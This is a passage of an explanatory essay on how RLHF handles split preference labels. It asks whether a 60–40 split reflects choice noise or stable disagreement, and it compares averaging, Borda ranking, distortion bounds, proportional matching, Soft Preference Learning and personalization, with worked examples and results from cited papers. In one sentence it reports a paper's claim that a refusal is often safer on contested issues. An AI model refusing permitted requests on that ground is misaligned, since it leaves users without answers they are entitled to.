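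Even a perfectly estimated mixture would not show whether the disagreement is stable. In the example of long, medium and short answers, the same split could arise if people did not differ at all. Each person might be in the mood for long answers on 60% of days and for short ones on the other 40%, independently of everyone else. With one label per person, the data would have exactly the same distribution as they would with permanent camps of 60% and 40%. A mixture model can recover two sets of scores in both cases, but the scores could belong to two groups of people or to two moods that everyone has. If they belong to moods, the split is choice noise, although it comes from changes in taste rather than careless reading.

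### Reward models that predict a spread

Some researchers have changed the reward model itself, so that it predicts a distribution of scores for each response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, built models of this kind to detect hidden context, their term for anything that influences a label but is not among the reward model's inputs. One version predicts a mean score m and a standard deviation v for each response. When a label favours A over B, the loss is

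−log Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(v_A² + v_B²)).

The expression inside Φ is from Thurstone's Case III, and a neural network supplies the means and spreads. The predicted spread would remain even with unlimited labels, because it does not measure the model's uncertainty from having too little data.

An ordinary reward model has a fixed amount of noise, so it can represent a 60–40 split only as a small score difference. A distributional model can also represent it as a large difference between the mean scores of two responses with wide spreads. Both descriptions fit the labels for one pair equally well. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, showed that part of this problem persists across a whole dataset, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choice rates unchanged. Comparisons with many other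 responses can show that one response has a wider spread than another, but not the absolute width of either spread. Fang and colleagues set the scale with extra labels that record whether each response exceeds each of two quality thresholds.

Fixing the units does not separate noise from disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context to include both the annotator's identity and Thurstone's random errors within one person. In the population model, v_A² + v_B² takes the place of τ² + s², and the loss is the same however that total is divided between τ² and s². In their simulation, a hidden coin flip decides whether some options have high or zero utility, and the researchers note that this could represent either irrationality or unobserved variables. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly cautions that its fitted scale need not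 measure annotation noise, because people may legitimately differ in their preferences.

What these models can do is detect that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested theirs on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. The reward model did not know which standard applied to a given label. To measure the effect, the researchers calculated

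r² = Var(m) / (Var(m) + average of v²),

the share of the variation in utility that the responses themselves account for. It was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for one trained on both. The model therefore picked up a systematic conflict between two standards that nobody had told it about.

Random errors by annotators would also lower r², so a low value in an unfamiliar dataset could have either cause. r² also depends heavily on the form of the model. A second version, which predicts probabilities for a set of fixed score levels instead of a normal distribution, gave an r² of 0.63 for the same helpfulness labels. This means 1 − r² is not a reliable estimate even of noise and disagreement combined.

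A developer who wants to avoid risky responses can use the spread in predicted scores without knowing what causes it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also scored each response by the lowest 1% of its predicted distribution, which penalizes responses with a wide spread. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the second version of their model had preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 32.1% of the time. The cautious scoring cut that to 13.4% without making the model less accurate at judging helpfulness. A developer deciding whether to personalize does need to know the cause, because a wide spread may come from people who want different responses or from people who would each answer differently if asked again.

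## Giving everyone the response with the higher average utility

A developer who reduces a 60–40 split in favour of response A to an average gives every user A, because A appears to be better on average. The labels usually support that conclusion if the split comes from choice noise, but if annotators stably disagree, response B can have the higher average utility even though most labels favour A.

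### When the split is noise

Suppose every annotator slightly prefers A but picks it only six times in ten. A is then the better response for all of them, and each label for B is a mistake about the annotator's own preference. Combining labels reduces the effect of these mistakes. The majority favours A 68% of the time with 5 independent labels, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. Giving everyone A follows that majority, whereas a model that produced B four times in ten would copy the mistakes.

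How much utility users lose from the copying depends on why people wavered. If they were nearly indifferent, the utility gap is only about 0.253 s. Users of a model that produces B 40% of the time then lose 0.4 × 0.253 s, or about 0.1 s, per response on average. A developer might happily accept that loss for some variety, such as between two good opening lines for a story, so the case for removing B is weak.

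If annotators chose B because they missed an error in it, the true gap could be far larger. With a gap of 5 s, users of the same model would lose 2 s per response, about twenty times as much. The case for removing B is then strong, provided the majority noticed the error.

### When the minority has more at stake

Now suppose that people differ in lasting ways. For 68% of them, A is better than B by 2 units of utility, and for the other 32% it is worse by 6. Everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with a choice precision of 1, so the majority pick A 88.1% of the time and the minority 0.25% of the time. The share of labels for A is

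0.68 × 0.881 + 0.32 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.60,

but the average utility gap is

0.68 × 2 − 0.32 × 6 = −0.56.

A gets 60% of the labels, but B has the higher average utility. A reward model fitted to this pair would score A about 0.404 higher than B. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a starting model that produces both responses equally often, training on that reward would raise A's share of responses to about 98%. Training on the true average gap would instead lower that share to about 0.4%.

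This happens because the logistic curve flattens near its ends, so once someone picks B almost every time, a stronger preference for B hardly changes their labels. If the minority lost 3 units instead of 6, A's share would rise only from 60.0% to 61.4%, but the average gap would move from −0.56 to +0.40.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe how this could happen with a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

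In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show that the loss has no upper limit. If 70% of people gain 1 from a response and 30% lose M, a standard reward model scores that response higher however large M is. They also derive each person's influence when utilities are linear in a response's features and the feature differences between paired responses are normally distributed. Influence is then proportional to the variance of the person's choices, p_i(1 − p_i), averaged over pairs, so it is greatest for people whose choices are close to 50/50 and almost zero for people who are nearly certain about every pair.

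Aouad and colleagues prove that if people's utility gaps are spread symmetrically around their mean, A wins more than half the labels exactly when its average utility is higher, so the majority's choice is still right. In a symmetric population with an average gap of zero, every person who prefers A by some amount has a counterpart who prefers B by the same amount. Their probabilities of choosing A add up to 1, so the labels split 50–50. Raising everyone's gap in A's favor by the same amount raises A's share above half.

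The normally distributed populations in the previous section meet this condition, so A had the higher average utility in all of them, even where 40% of people preferred B. The 68–32 population does not meet it, because the majority are 2.56 above the mean and the minority are 5.44 below it.

### Why anonymous labels cannot settle it

Anonymous labels on a pair cannot show whether the gaps are symmetric. If everyone had a gap of 0.404 in favor of A, the labels would split 60–40, the same as in the 68–32 population, but A would have the higher average utility, whereas B has it in the 68–32 population.

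Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this as Proposition 5.1. It covers any set of two or more responses, two or more types of people, and choice probabilities that change continuously with utility. No algorithm can then learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous labels. It cannot even beat chance by a fixed margin if the number of labels it needs depends only on the average utilities. For two responses, one of their proofs goes as follows:

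1. Start with any population, such as the 68–32 one, whose average gap is −0.56.
2. Multiply everyone's gap by 100, then add indifferent people until the original population makes up 1% of the total. The average gap is still −0.56.
3. Almost everyone now picks at random, so A gets 50.2% of the labels. With a factor of 10,000 instead of 100, it gets 50.002%.
4. Do the same with A and B swapped. The average gap is now +0.56, but the labels again split almost exactly 50–50.
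5. As the factor grows, the two sets of labels become indistinguishable. An algorithm limited to a fixed number of labels cannot beat chance on both.

The proof relies on a tiny minority with enormous stakes, which may be unrealistic, but the 60–40 example doesn't require such extreme stakes. Halpern and colleagues attribute the problem to the shape of the curve that relates utility gaps to the probability of each choice. If the probability of choosing A increased linearly with the gap, the average gap could be calculated directly from the share of labels favoring A.

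A developer with enough information about annotators can recover average utility. Suppose there are two equally common types of people, with gaps (A's utility minus B's) of 2 and −6, and the developer collects a label from each type on every pair. The odds of both choosing A rather than both choosing B are e² × e⁻⁶ = e⁻⁴, and the exponent is twice the average gap of −2. Shirali and colleagues used this to build a training method that keeps only the comparisons on which all types agree. They also proved that, with more than three types, a method of this kind must discard every split comparison if it is to train the language model directly and still find the right answer reliably. Fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the scores avoids discarding these comparisons but requires more training.

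### What a single reward model ranks by

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a reward model trained on anonymous labels ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random response from the pool used for comparisons.

The proof is short if labels are unlimited and every response can have any score. Setting the slope of the loss in the score r_y of response y to zero gives

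average over z of σ(r_y − r_z) = average over z of P(y beats z),

where z is a response drawn from the pool. The right side is the Borda count of y. The left side rises with r_y, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

The Borda count follows the majority when there are only two responses, but with three or more it can favour a compromise that few people like much. Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of reader.

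| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for readers who love long summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for readers who love short summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for readers who mildly prefer medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 49.9% | 50.2% | 49.9% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. Two thirds of readers prefer medium to long, and the Borda count ignores how strongly the remaining third prefer long. The medium summary's lead is tiny, so at a KL coefficient of 0.1 the trained model would produce it only about 14% more often than either of the others, if it started out producing all three equally often. Training on average utility would make the model produce long and short summaries 28 times as often as medium ones. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda rewards broad acceptability, which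 suits a developer looking for consensus, but that critics have long faulted it for favouring bland options.

The Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the pool. Suppose half of people value response X at 6 and Y at 1, and the other half value X at 3 and Y at 9. Y has the higher average utility, 5 against 4.5, and narrowly wins the direct comparison. Adding a response Z that everyone values at 2 puts X ahead of Y, with Borda counts of 62% and 55%, because half of people usually prefer Z to Y. This happens even though Z is nobody's favourite. Similarly, a response that wins a direct comparison 60–40 can have the lower Borda count.

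Shirali and colleagues tested how often the pool matters with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of people valued each answer option, then varied how often each option appeared in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed in 306 questions (20%), and the top option changed in 136. In half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. These figures measure sensitivity to the pool, not how often Borda and average utility disagree. The estimates also assume that everyone in a group shares the same utilities, so they count any disagreement within a group as noise.

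In one question, about 5,100 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With all options sampled equally, the option Borda ranked first was only the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. Ranking by average utility put "not at all likely" first.

Language models make the pool especially arbitrary, because they generate many near-copies of the same answer and each copy counts as another opponent. The Borda result also applies to an ideal reward model. Halpern and colleagues report that a model whose scores must be linear in a response's features can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. Developers who replace the labels with majority votes before training get the Copeland rule instead, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

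### How much average utility training can lose

A wrong ranking does little harm if the responses are almost equally good on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible harm using distortion, a concept from voting theory. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility any model could deliver by the average utility the trained model delivers. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means the model may deliver only half the highest possible average utility.

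Their analysis puts each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and gives everyone the same choice precision λ. Most of the bounds involve the quantity

D(λ) = (λ/2) × (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ)),

which is close to 1 when λ is small and close to λ/2 when λ is large. With unlimited labels, the main results are:

- If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D(λ) when there are many possible responses.
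- RLHF without a KL limit has a distortion of at most D(λ)², or about λ²/4 for large λ. Its worst case is at least about λ.
- RLHF with a KL limit can have a distortion that grows exponentially with λ. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, no bound based on λ exists.
- Nash learning from human feedback achieves D(λ), the best possible guarantee, with or without a KL limit. It assigns no scores. It looks for a model whose responses win at least half of comparisons, on average, against those of any other permitted model.

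| Choice precision λ | How often a person picks the better response at the largest possible gap | Best possible guarantee, D(λ) | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit, D(λ)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The worst case gets worse as people choose more precisely, because a slight preference and a strong one then produce the same label. When people choose noisily, the logistic probability that they pick A rises almost linearly with how much they prefer it, over the possible range of utility gaps. Labels from many people can therefore carry information about the intensity of preferences only if each person's choices are somewhat noisy.

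In the example population behind the lower bound, at λ = 5, 19.9% of people value one special response at 1 and the other responses at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. Labels for every pair of responses then split 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.199, about 2.5 times the 0.080 average of each other response, but the labels don't show which response is special.

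The 68–32 example fits the same framework. Suppose λ is 6, and A has a utility of 1/3 for the majority and 0 for the minority, while B has a utility of 0 for the majority and 1 for the minority. The choice probabilities are the same as before. Average utility is 0.227 for A and 0.32 for B, so giving everyone A has a distortion of 1.41, well within the best guarantee of 3.01. With only these two responses and no KL limit, Nash learning would also give everyone A, because A wins the majority of labels. Nash learning therefore limits the possible loss but can still choose the response with the lower average utility.

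Later work makes the exponential result for RLHF less alarming. In the example behind that result, nearly all comparisons involve one of three responses, which the starting model almost never produces. The scores fit those comparisons well but misrank the other two responses, which are the only ones the KL limit allows the trained model to produce often. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues proved in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the problem comes from this mismatch between the compared responses and those the starting model produces. They studied a version of RLHF that cuts off extreme scores. If the compared responses come from the starting model, the distortion of this version is at most a constant multiple of λ, the same order as the best possible guarantee. With a mismatch, distortion in a representative case grows roughly as λB, where B is a bound on how far apart the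 two distributions are on a logarithmic scale.

Two other papers refine the measure. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) derives bounds that depend on the number of features that determine utility, so adding near-copies of a response does not weaken them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how the loss arises between particular people or groups, which a population average does not show.

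### The case for average utility

Unlike a vote count, average utility reflects how much is at stake for each person. Aouad and colleagues justify it with the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If individuals and society both rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not require equal weights, so counting everyone equally is a further moral choice.

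A person's choices depend only on differences in utility, so adding 10 to all of one person's utilities doesn't change their choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum of people's utilities is the only way to rank responses that such changes never affect.

Adding a constant to one group's utilities can change the choice made by a rule that picks the response whose worst-off recipient does best, but it doesn't change which response has the higher average utility. Suppose the majority in the 68–32 example values A at 2 and B at 0, and the minority values A at 0 and B at 6. If we add 10 to the majority's utilities, the worst-off rule chooses B, because the worst-off person gets 6 from B and 0 from A. If we add 10 to the minority's utilities instead, it chooses A, because the worst-off person gets 2 from A and 0 from B. A's average utility minus B's is −0.56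 in both cases. Distortion has a similar weakness, because it is a ratio and changes with the choice of zero point.

### Comparing intensities between people

Averaging also needs a common unit, which choices don't provide because only the product of choice precision and utility gap can be inferred from them. The 68–32 example assumed a precision of 1 for everyone, so the minority's near-certainty implied a loss of 6. If the minority's precision is instead 3 while the majority's stays at 1, the same labels imply a loss of only 2. The average gap is then 0.68 × 2 − 0.32 × 2 = +0.72, so A is the better response on average.

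Asking each person the same question a thousand times would not separate how strongly they prefer a response from how precisely they choose, because more answers only give a better estimate of the product of the two. The results on distortion avoid this problem by assuming that everyone chooses with equal precision. Without that assumption, a developer who averages fitted utilities gives extra weight to people who answer consistently, whether because they care more or because they are more careful.

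Other measures of intensity, such as response times, also need assumptions. Ratings of how much better one response is than another depend on how each person uses the scale, and they give people who want more influence a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that, with anonymous comparisons too, annotators can sometimes gain influence over a Borda ranking by misreporting their preferences.

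### Protecting minorities

Choosing the response with the higher average utility protects a minority only if its total losses outweigh the majority's total gains. If the 32% each lost 4 units instead of 6, the average gap would be 0.68 × 2 − 0.32 × 4 = +0.08. Everyone would then get A, although each person in the minority would lose twice as much as each person in the majority would gain.

The average also ignores how evenly benefits are spread. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but a rule that multiplies utilities instead of adding them ranks the first response higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Shirali and colleagues also accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. One anonymous label per person is not enough to apply such a rule, because the labels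 can look the same whether everyone is indifferent or two camps strongly disagree.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested how a single shared policy affects particular groups. They used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person in the training data, and measured the results on people held out of training. The six overlapping groups included one of everyone and others based on characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. They compared the shared policy with the best single policy for each group under the same KL limit.

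Compared with choosing coffees at random, Nash learning raised average utility for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, up from 1.12 under random choice. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced it to 1.08. Brodkey and colleagues also proved that, with enough comparisons, their method achieves the D(λ) guarantee for every named group at once, even though each person contributes only one label. The method requires the developer to know which groups each person belongs to, both when collecting labels and when choosing a response.

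## Producing both responses in proportion

Matching, which produces response A six times in ten and response B four times in ten, may sound like the most faithful use of the labels, but it agrees with them less often than giving everyone A. If the model always produces A, a randomly drawn label favours the model's response 60% of the time. If the model matches the split, the response and the label are both A or both B only

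0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

of the time. More generally, a model that produces A with probability q agrees with a random label with probability 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1. Only the average personal choice probability enters the formula, so the result is the same for stable disagreement and for choice noise. Average utility works the same way, because a mixture can never have a higher average than the better of the two responses. Matching therefore needs a reason other than expected agreement.

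The cause of the split does affect who gains and who loses. The table shows how often people receive the response they prefer.

| | 60% who firmly prefer A | 40% who firmly prefer B | Everyone, if all lean to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Matching | 60% | 40% | 60% |

When annotators fall into two camps, producing both responses in proportion to the labels makes the minority better off and the majority worse off. But if every annotator leans towards A, it gives all of them the other response two times in five, which benefits nobody.

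### A share for each group

The most common reason for matching is that it represents minorities in proportion to their size. This reason applies only if the disagreement is stable, because otherwise response B doesn't represent any group of people.

Even with two firm camps, a 60–40 lottery is not the only fair answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a voting method called a maximal lottery, which mixes responses with probabilities chosen so that no other mixture would win on average if people voted between one response drawn from each. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the maximal lottery always produces A. It mixes responses when majority preferences form a cycle. For example, if three equal groups rank responses as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, then two thirds of people prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X respectively, and the lottery gives each response a probability of one third. Someone can therefore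 favour randomizing in principle and still reject it for a 60–40 pair.

Matching also ignores which camp a user belongs to, so it sends B to 40% of the people who dislike it and only 40% of those who want it. A developer who knew each user's camp could serve both groups better. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* warns that on highly contested issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the population's views.

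### An accurate picture of opinion

A second reason is that people may use a model to find out what others think. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a new vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The right choice may depend on whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80, and a model that always names the majority's favourite doesn't show how large the majority is.

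Whether this reason needs stable disagreement depends on the question. A forecast that 60% of orders will be for dish A holds whether the same customers order it every time or each customer orders it on three visits in five. But to estimate how many customers would be unhappy without dish B, the chain needs to know which of these explains the split.

When a model produces responses in proportion, though, a user who asks once gets A or B and no hint that opinion is divided. Every user would learn more from reading that about 60% of people prefer A. Proportional responses show the split well only to someone who collects many of them, such as a researcher using the model to simulate a survey.

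### Variety and repeated attempts

Varied responses can be useful even without stable disagreement between people. Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained with direct preference optimization for short stories about a doctor, and it repeatedly gave the doctor the same name. They also cite Kobak and colleagues' finding that words ChatGPT tends to use became far more common in academic papers after its release. If people are nearly indifferent between two openings or two synonyms, they lose little when a model produces both, and a million users don't all get the same one.

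But variety is no reason to prefer 60–40 to other mixtures. Two stories drawn from a model that matches the 60–40 split have different openings 48% of the time, and an even mixture would raise that to 50%.

Slocum and colleagues also give a mathematical example. Suppose that 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use synthetic methods, which reason directly from the figure, and 40% use coordinates. A new problem can be solved only with coordinates, so a model that always uses the majority's method will never solve it. If every attempt with coordinates succeeds, a model that matches the 60/40 split has a 92% chance of solving it within five attempts. A model trained in the ordinary way with a KL coefficient of 0.1 would use coordinates in about 1.7% of attempts and has a 16% chance of solving it within ten.

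Here, someone can check the attempts and keep the one that works, so the best mixture depends on how often each method succeeds. That may have little to do with how often annotators preferred it, and their reasons for preferring either method are irrelevant.

### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues worked out what training would have to maximise for the model to reproduce the reward model's choice probabilities. They replaced the KL penalty with an unknown function R of each response's probability and asked which functions would give the matching result. The answer is R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the outcome. Its average is the entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability. Training then maximises

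average reward + entropy.

For two responses, with d the reward difference and q the chance of producing A, the quantity to maximise is

q r_A + (1 − q) r_B − q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q).

Setting its slope to zero gives log(q/(1 − q)) = d. With d = log(1.5), the odds of A are 1.5, so the model produces A 60% of the time.

This result does not depend on the starting model. Ordinary training with a KL coefficient of 1 matches the split when the model starts out equally likely to produce either response, but if it started out producing A only 10% of the time, training would raise that to about 14%. Xiao and colleagues found that such lopsided starting points were common in two small language models, perhaps because the probability of a response shrinks with every extra word. When one response is short and the other long, the starting odds can heavily favor either one.

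Leaving out the starting model creates a different problem, because entropy rewards spreading probability over every possible string of text, and almost all of those strings are nonsense. When Xiao and colleagues applied their formula directly to OPT-1.3B, the smaller of the two models, it stopped writing natural sentences. Its perplexity, roughly the number of options it was choosing between for each word or piece of a word, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary training.

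Near-copies cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the model can produce A or any of three paraphrases of B, and A beats each paraphrase 60–40. The formula gives the four responses odds of 1.5 : 1 : 1 : 1, so A appears only a third of the time. Matching the split on every pair of responses therefore doesn't guarantee matching the split between the ideas they express.

To keep the text readable, Xiao and colleagues used a conditional version that applies the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model. They measured success by how far the trained model's relative probabilities for two responses diverged from the reward model's prediction, with 0 being a perfect match. The divergence fell from 2.23 with ordinary training to 1.57 with the conditional version for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

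These improvements still leave the models a long way from matching. On a 60–40 pair, a model that always produced A would have a divergence of 0.51, and one that always produced B would have 0.92. An average of 1.57 means that Llama often put most of its probability on responses to which the reward model gave little chance. The conditional version also typically had lower entropy than ordinary training, so its output was less varied by that measure, and in the Llama comparison its responses were more than twice as long. (Penn DBEI, a University of Pennsylvania department, has since announced the paper's publication in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*.)

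### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues kept the starting model but gave it a separate weight. The KL divergence is the difference between two quantities:

KL divergence = cross-entropy − entropy.

The cross-entropy is high when the trained model produces responses that the starting model finds unlikely. The KL penalty therefore keeps the model close to its starting point and rewards variety, and one coefficient controls both. Developers usually set that coefficient low so that the model is free to learn, which also leaves little reward for variety. Soft Preference Learning maximises

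average reward + α × entropy − γ × cross-entropy.

(Slocum and colleagues write β for γ.) Ordinary training is the special case in which α and γ both equal the KL coefficient. For two responses the solution is

log(q/(1 − q)) = [d + γ log(q₀/(1 − q₀))] / α,

where q₀ is the starting model's chance of producing A. With α = 1 and q₀ = 0.5, the model produces A 60% of the time, however small γ is. If the starting model produced A only 10% of the time, α = 1 and γ = 0.1 would give 54.6%, so a weak pull from the starting model remains. Setting γ to 0 removes it and gives Xiao and colleagues' original formula.

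Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. In the chat experiment, they generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of variety. The usual way to get more variety is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes each next word more random. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than raising the temperature did on all nine pairs, and a better one than every sampling method they tried on six. Quality still fell as variety rose, but the text did not turn into gibberish as it did at high sampling temperatures.

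In the mathematics experiment, the model had up to 128 attempts at each problem. On the hardest grade-school problems, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than ordinary training and needed only 84 attempts to match ordinary training's result with 128. Ordinary training did best on easy and medium problems. A setting of α = 0.12 and γ = 0.1 did fairly well throughout. Under that setting, a 60–40 pair that started from equal odds would come out at about 97–3, so these results support slightly more variety than usual but provide little evidence about full matching.

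In a third experiment, which used multiple-choice questions with known answers, models trained with a larger α had confidence levels closer to their accuracy. This is useful, but it differs from matching, which concerns how often people prefer each response.

### Is the minority share worth keeping?

Slocum and colleagues make two remarks about noise that seem to conflict. When they discuss synonyms, they describe the variation as random noise that a model should preserve. Later they report that their method worked best somewhere between ordinary training and full matching. They suggest that quality may have dropped at large α because of noise in the dataset, which a stronger tilt towards the majority would filter out.

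Both remarks can be right, because a person who wavers between two good words and a person who clicks the wrong button produce the same kind of label. Preserving the variation that comes from wavering does little harm, but preserving the variation that comes from misclicks means deliberately producing responses that nobody wanted.

There is little evidence that errors caused the drop in quality. Slocum and colleagues cite *ULMA* (2023), by Tianchi Cai and colleagues, for the claim that much of the 37% disagreement in their training data, HH-RLHF, is random noise. *ULMA* is about a method for training on ratings of single responses, not the consistency of annotators. Slocum and colleagues also did not vary the amount of noise to see whether the drop in quality changed with it. Large values of α could also hurt quality by spreading probability over weak responses that the annotators never compared.

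*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes training losses that correct for wrong labels. According to its lay summary, real-world datasets contain up to 40% errors from human mistakes or biases. At a 40% error rate, every minority label in a 60–40 split could be an error. But if the split came from two groups with firm, opposing preferences, the same correction would erase the minority's preference.

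A label can be wrong for reasons other than choice noise. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists annotator mistakes, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and careless or hostile feedback as sources of wrong labels. A careless annotator may answer differently next time, but one who lacks the relevant expertise may give the same wrong answer every time.

### Calibrating a set of reward models

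*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Daniel Halpern and colleagues, reproduces the split with several reward models instead of one. Each model has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the models that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. For the 60–40 pair, one model with weight 0.6 that scores A higher and another with weight 0.4 that scores B higher would be enough.

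The developer then trains a separate language model on each reward model. Choosing between these language models at random, in proportion to their weights, gives matching. The developer could also show users several answers, combine the answers into one, or let users pick the model that suits them. Each language model learns from one consistent set of scores, so it can keep to one point of view across a conversation. Soft Preference Learning instead builds the variation into a single model.

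A small set of reward models can come close to the population's split. If k annotators' preferences are drawn at random, the share of them who prefer A estimates the population's share with an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 / k. With 24 annotators that is 0.01, a typical gap of 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed grows no faster than one divided by the permitted squared error. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they build theirs step by step, fitting each new reward model to the part of the split that the earlier ones don't account for.

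They tested this on four datasets, one of which used model scores instead of human annotations. Two to four reward models were often enough to fit the splits on new prompts better than any single model. The comparison counts only which response a reward model scores higher, so a single model must assign 100% to one side and has a squared error of at least 0.4² = 0.16 on a 60–40 pair. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of 0.405 predicts the 60% share exactly. The advantage of using several reward models is having different rankings to train on.

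The definition assumes that every annotator has a fixed preference, with no choice noise. If all 100 annotators prefer A but each picks it six times in ten, only 60% of the labels favor A. A set calibrated to those labels gives 40% of its weight to reward models that prefer B, even though no annotator does. If everyone prefers A and just 10% of the labels are slips, those models still get 10% of the weight.

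More annotators would not fix this. With four labels per pair, chance adds an average squared error of 0.24/4 = 0.06 on a 60–40 pair. That error shrinks with more labels, but choice noise would still bias the labels towards an even split. The paper's rule for removing outliers would not help either. It removes a reward model only if that model disagrees with annotators more than twice as often as the best possible one. If every pair split 60–40, a model that always preferred the minority's choice would disagree with 60% of labels and the best one with 40%, so the rule would keep it.

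### When the minority missed a mistake

Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. Response A is correct. Response B is better written but gives a dangerously high figure. Sixty per cent of annotators notice the mistake and choose A, and the rest miss it and choose B.

A model that matches these labels gives the wrong dose 40% of the time, or 400,000 times in a million requests. Ordinary training with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and equal starting odds would reduce that to about 17,000, and always giving A would reduce it to zero. In the geometry example, a failed attempt did little harm because someone could check it and try again. A user who asks about a dose gets one answer and may have no way to check it.

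The mistake could produce either kind of split. If each annotator skims the responses and overlooks the figure 40% of the time, the split is choice noise. If the same 40% of annotators don't know the correct dose, they will choose B whenever they see the pair, and their labels will look exactly like a firm preference. Matching the split is a bad idea in both cases, so stable disagreement can justify giving a group its share only if the group would still want B after learning about the mistake.

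Xiao and colleagues avoid such cases by asking for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or preference. That restriction is sensible, but a developer can't use the 60–40 split to identify those prompts, because a question about faith after a loss and a question about a painkiller can both produce it.

Always following the majority has its own risk, because most annotators may have missed the mistake. If the labels favour the wrong dose 60–40, the majority response is always wrong, while matching the split is right 40% of the time. If the majority is right with probability c on questions of this kind, so is always following it, while matching is right with probability 0.6c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.4 + 0.2c. Matching is therefore more accurate only if c is below one half, and a developer who knew that would do better still by always choosing the minority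 response.

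## Giving different people different responses

Giving everyone response A and matching the split both ignore who is asking. Personalization takes the person into account, but it can help only if people have stable differences in which response they prefer.

### The most that personalization can gain

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses a game to explain the possible gain. A player picks response A or B, a random user labels the pair, and the player wins if the label favours the player's pick. A player who knows only that 60% of labels favour A should always pick A, and wins 60% of the time.

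Now let the player see who the user is before picking, and suppose the player knows that user's personal choice probability p_i. The best pick is A if p_i is above 0.5 and B if it is below, so the player wins with probability max(p_i, 1 − p_i). The average over users,

E[max(p_i, 1 − p_i)],

is the highest accuracy that any personalized model can reach on new labels. It differs widely among the three populations that all produce a 60–40 split:

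- With noise only, p_i is 0.6 for everyone. The player picks A for every user and wins 60% of the time, so knowing the user adds nothing.
- With noise and disagreement equal, 64% of people prefer A and choose it 78% of the time on average. The other 36% prefer B and choose it 72% of the time. The player wins about 0.64 × 0.78 + 0.36 × 0.72, or 76% of the time.
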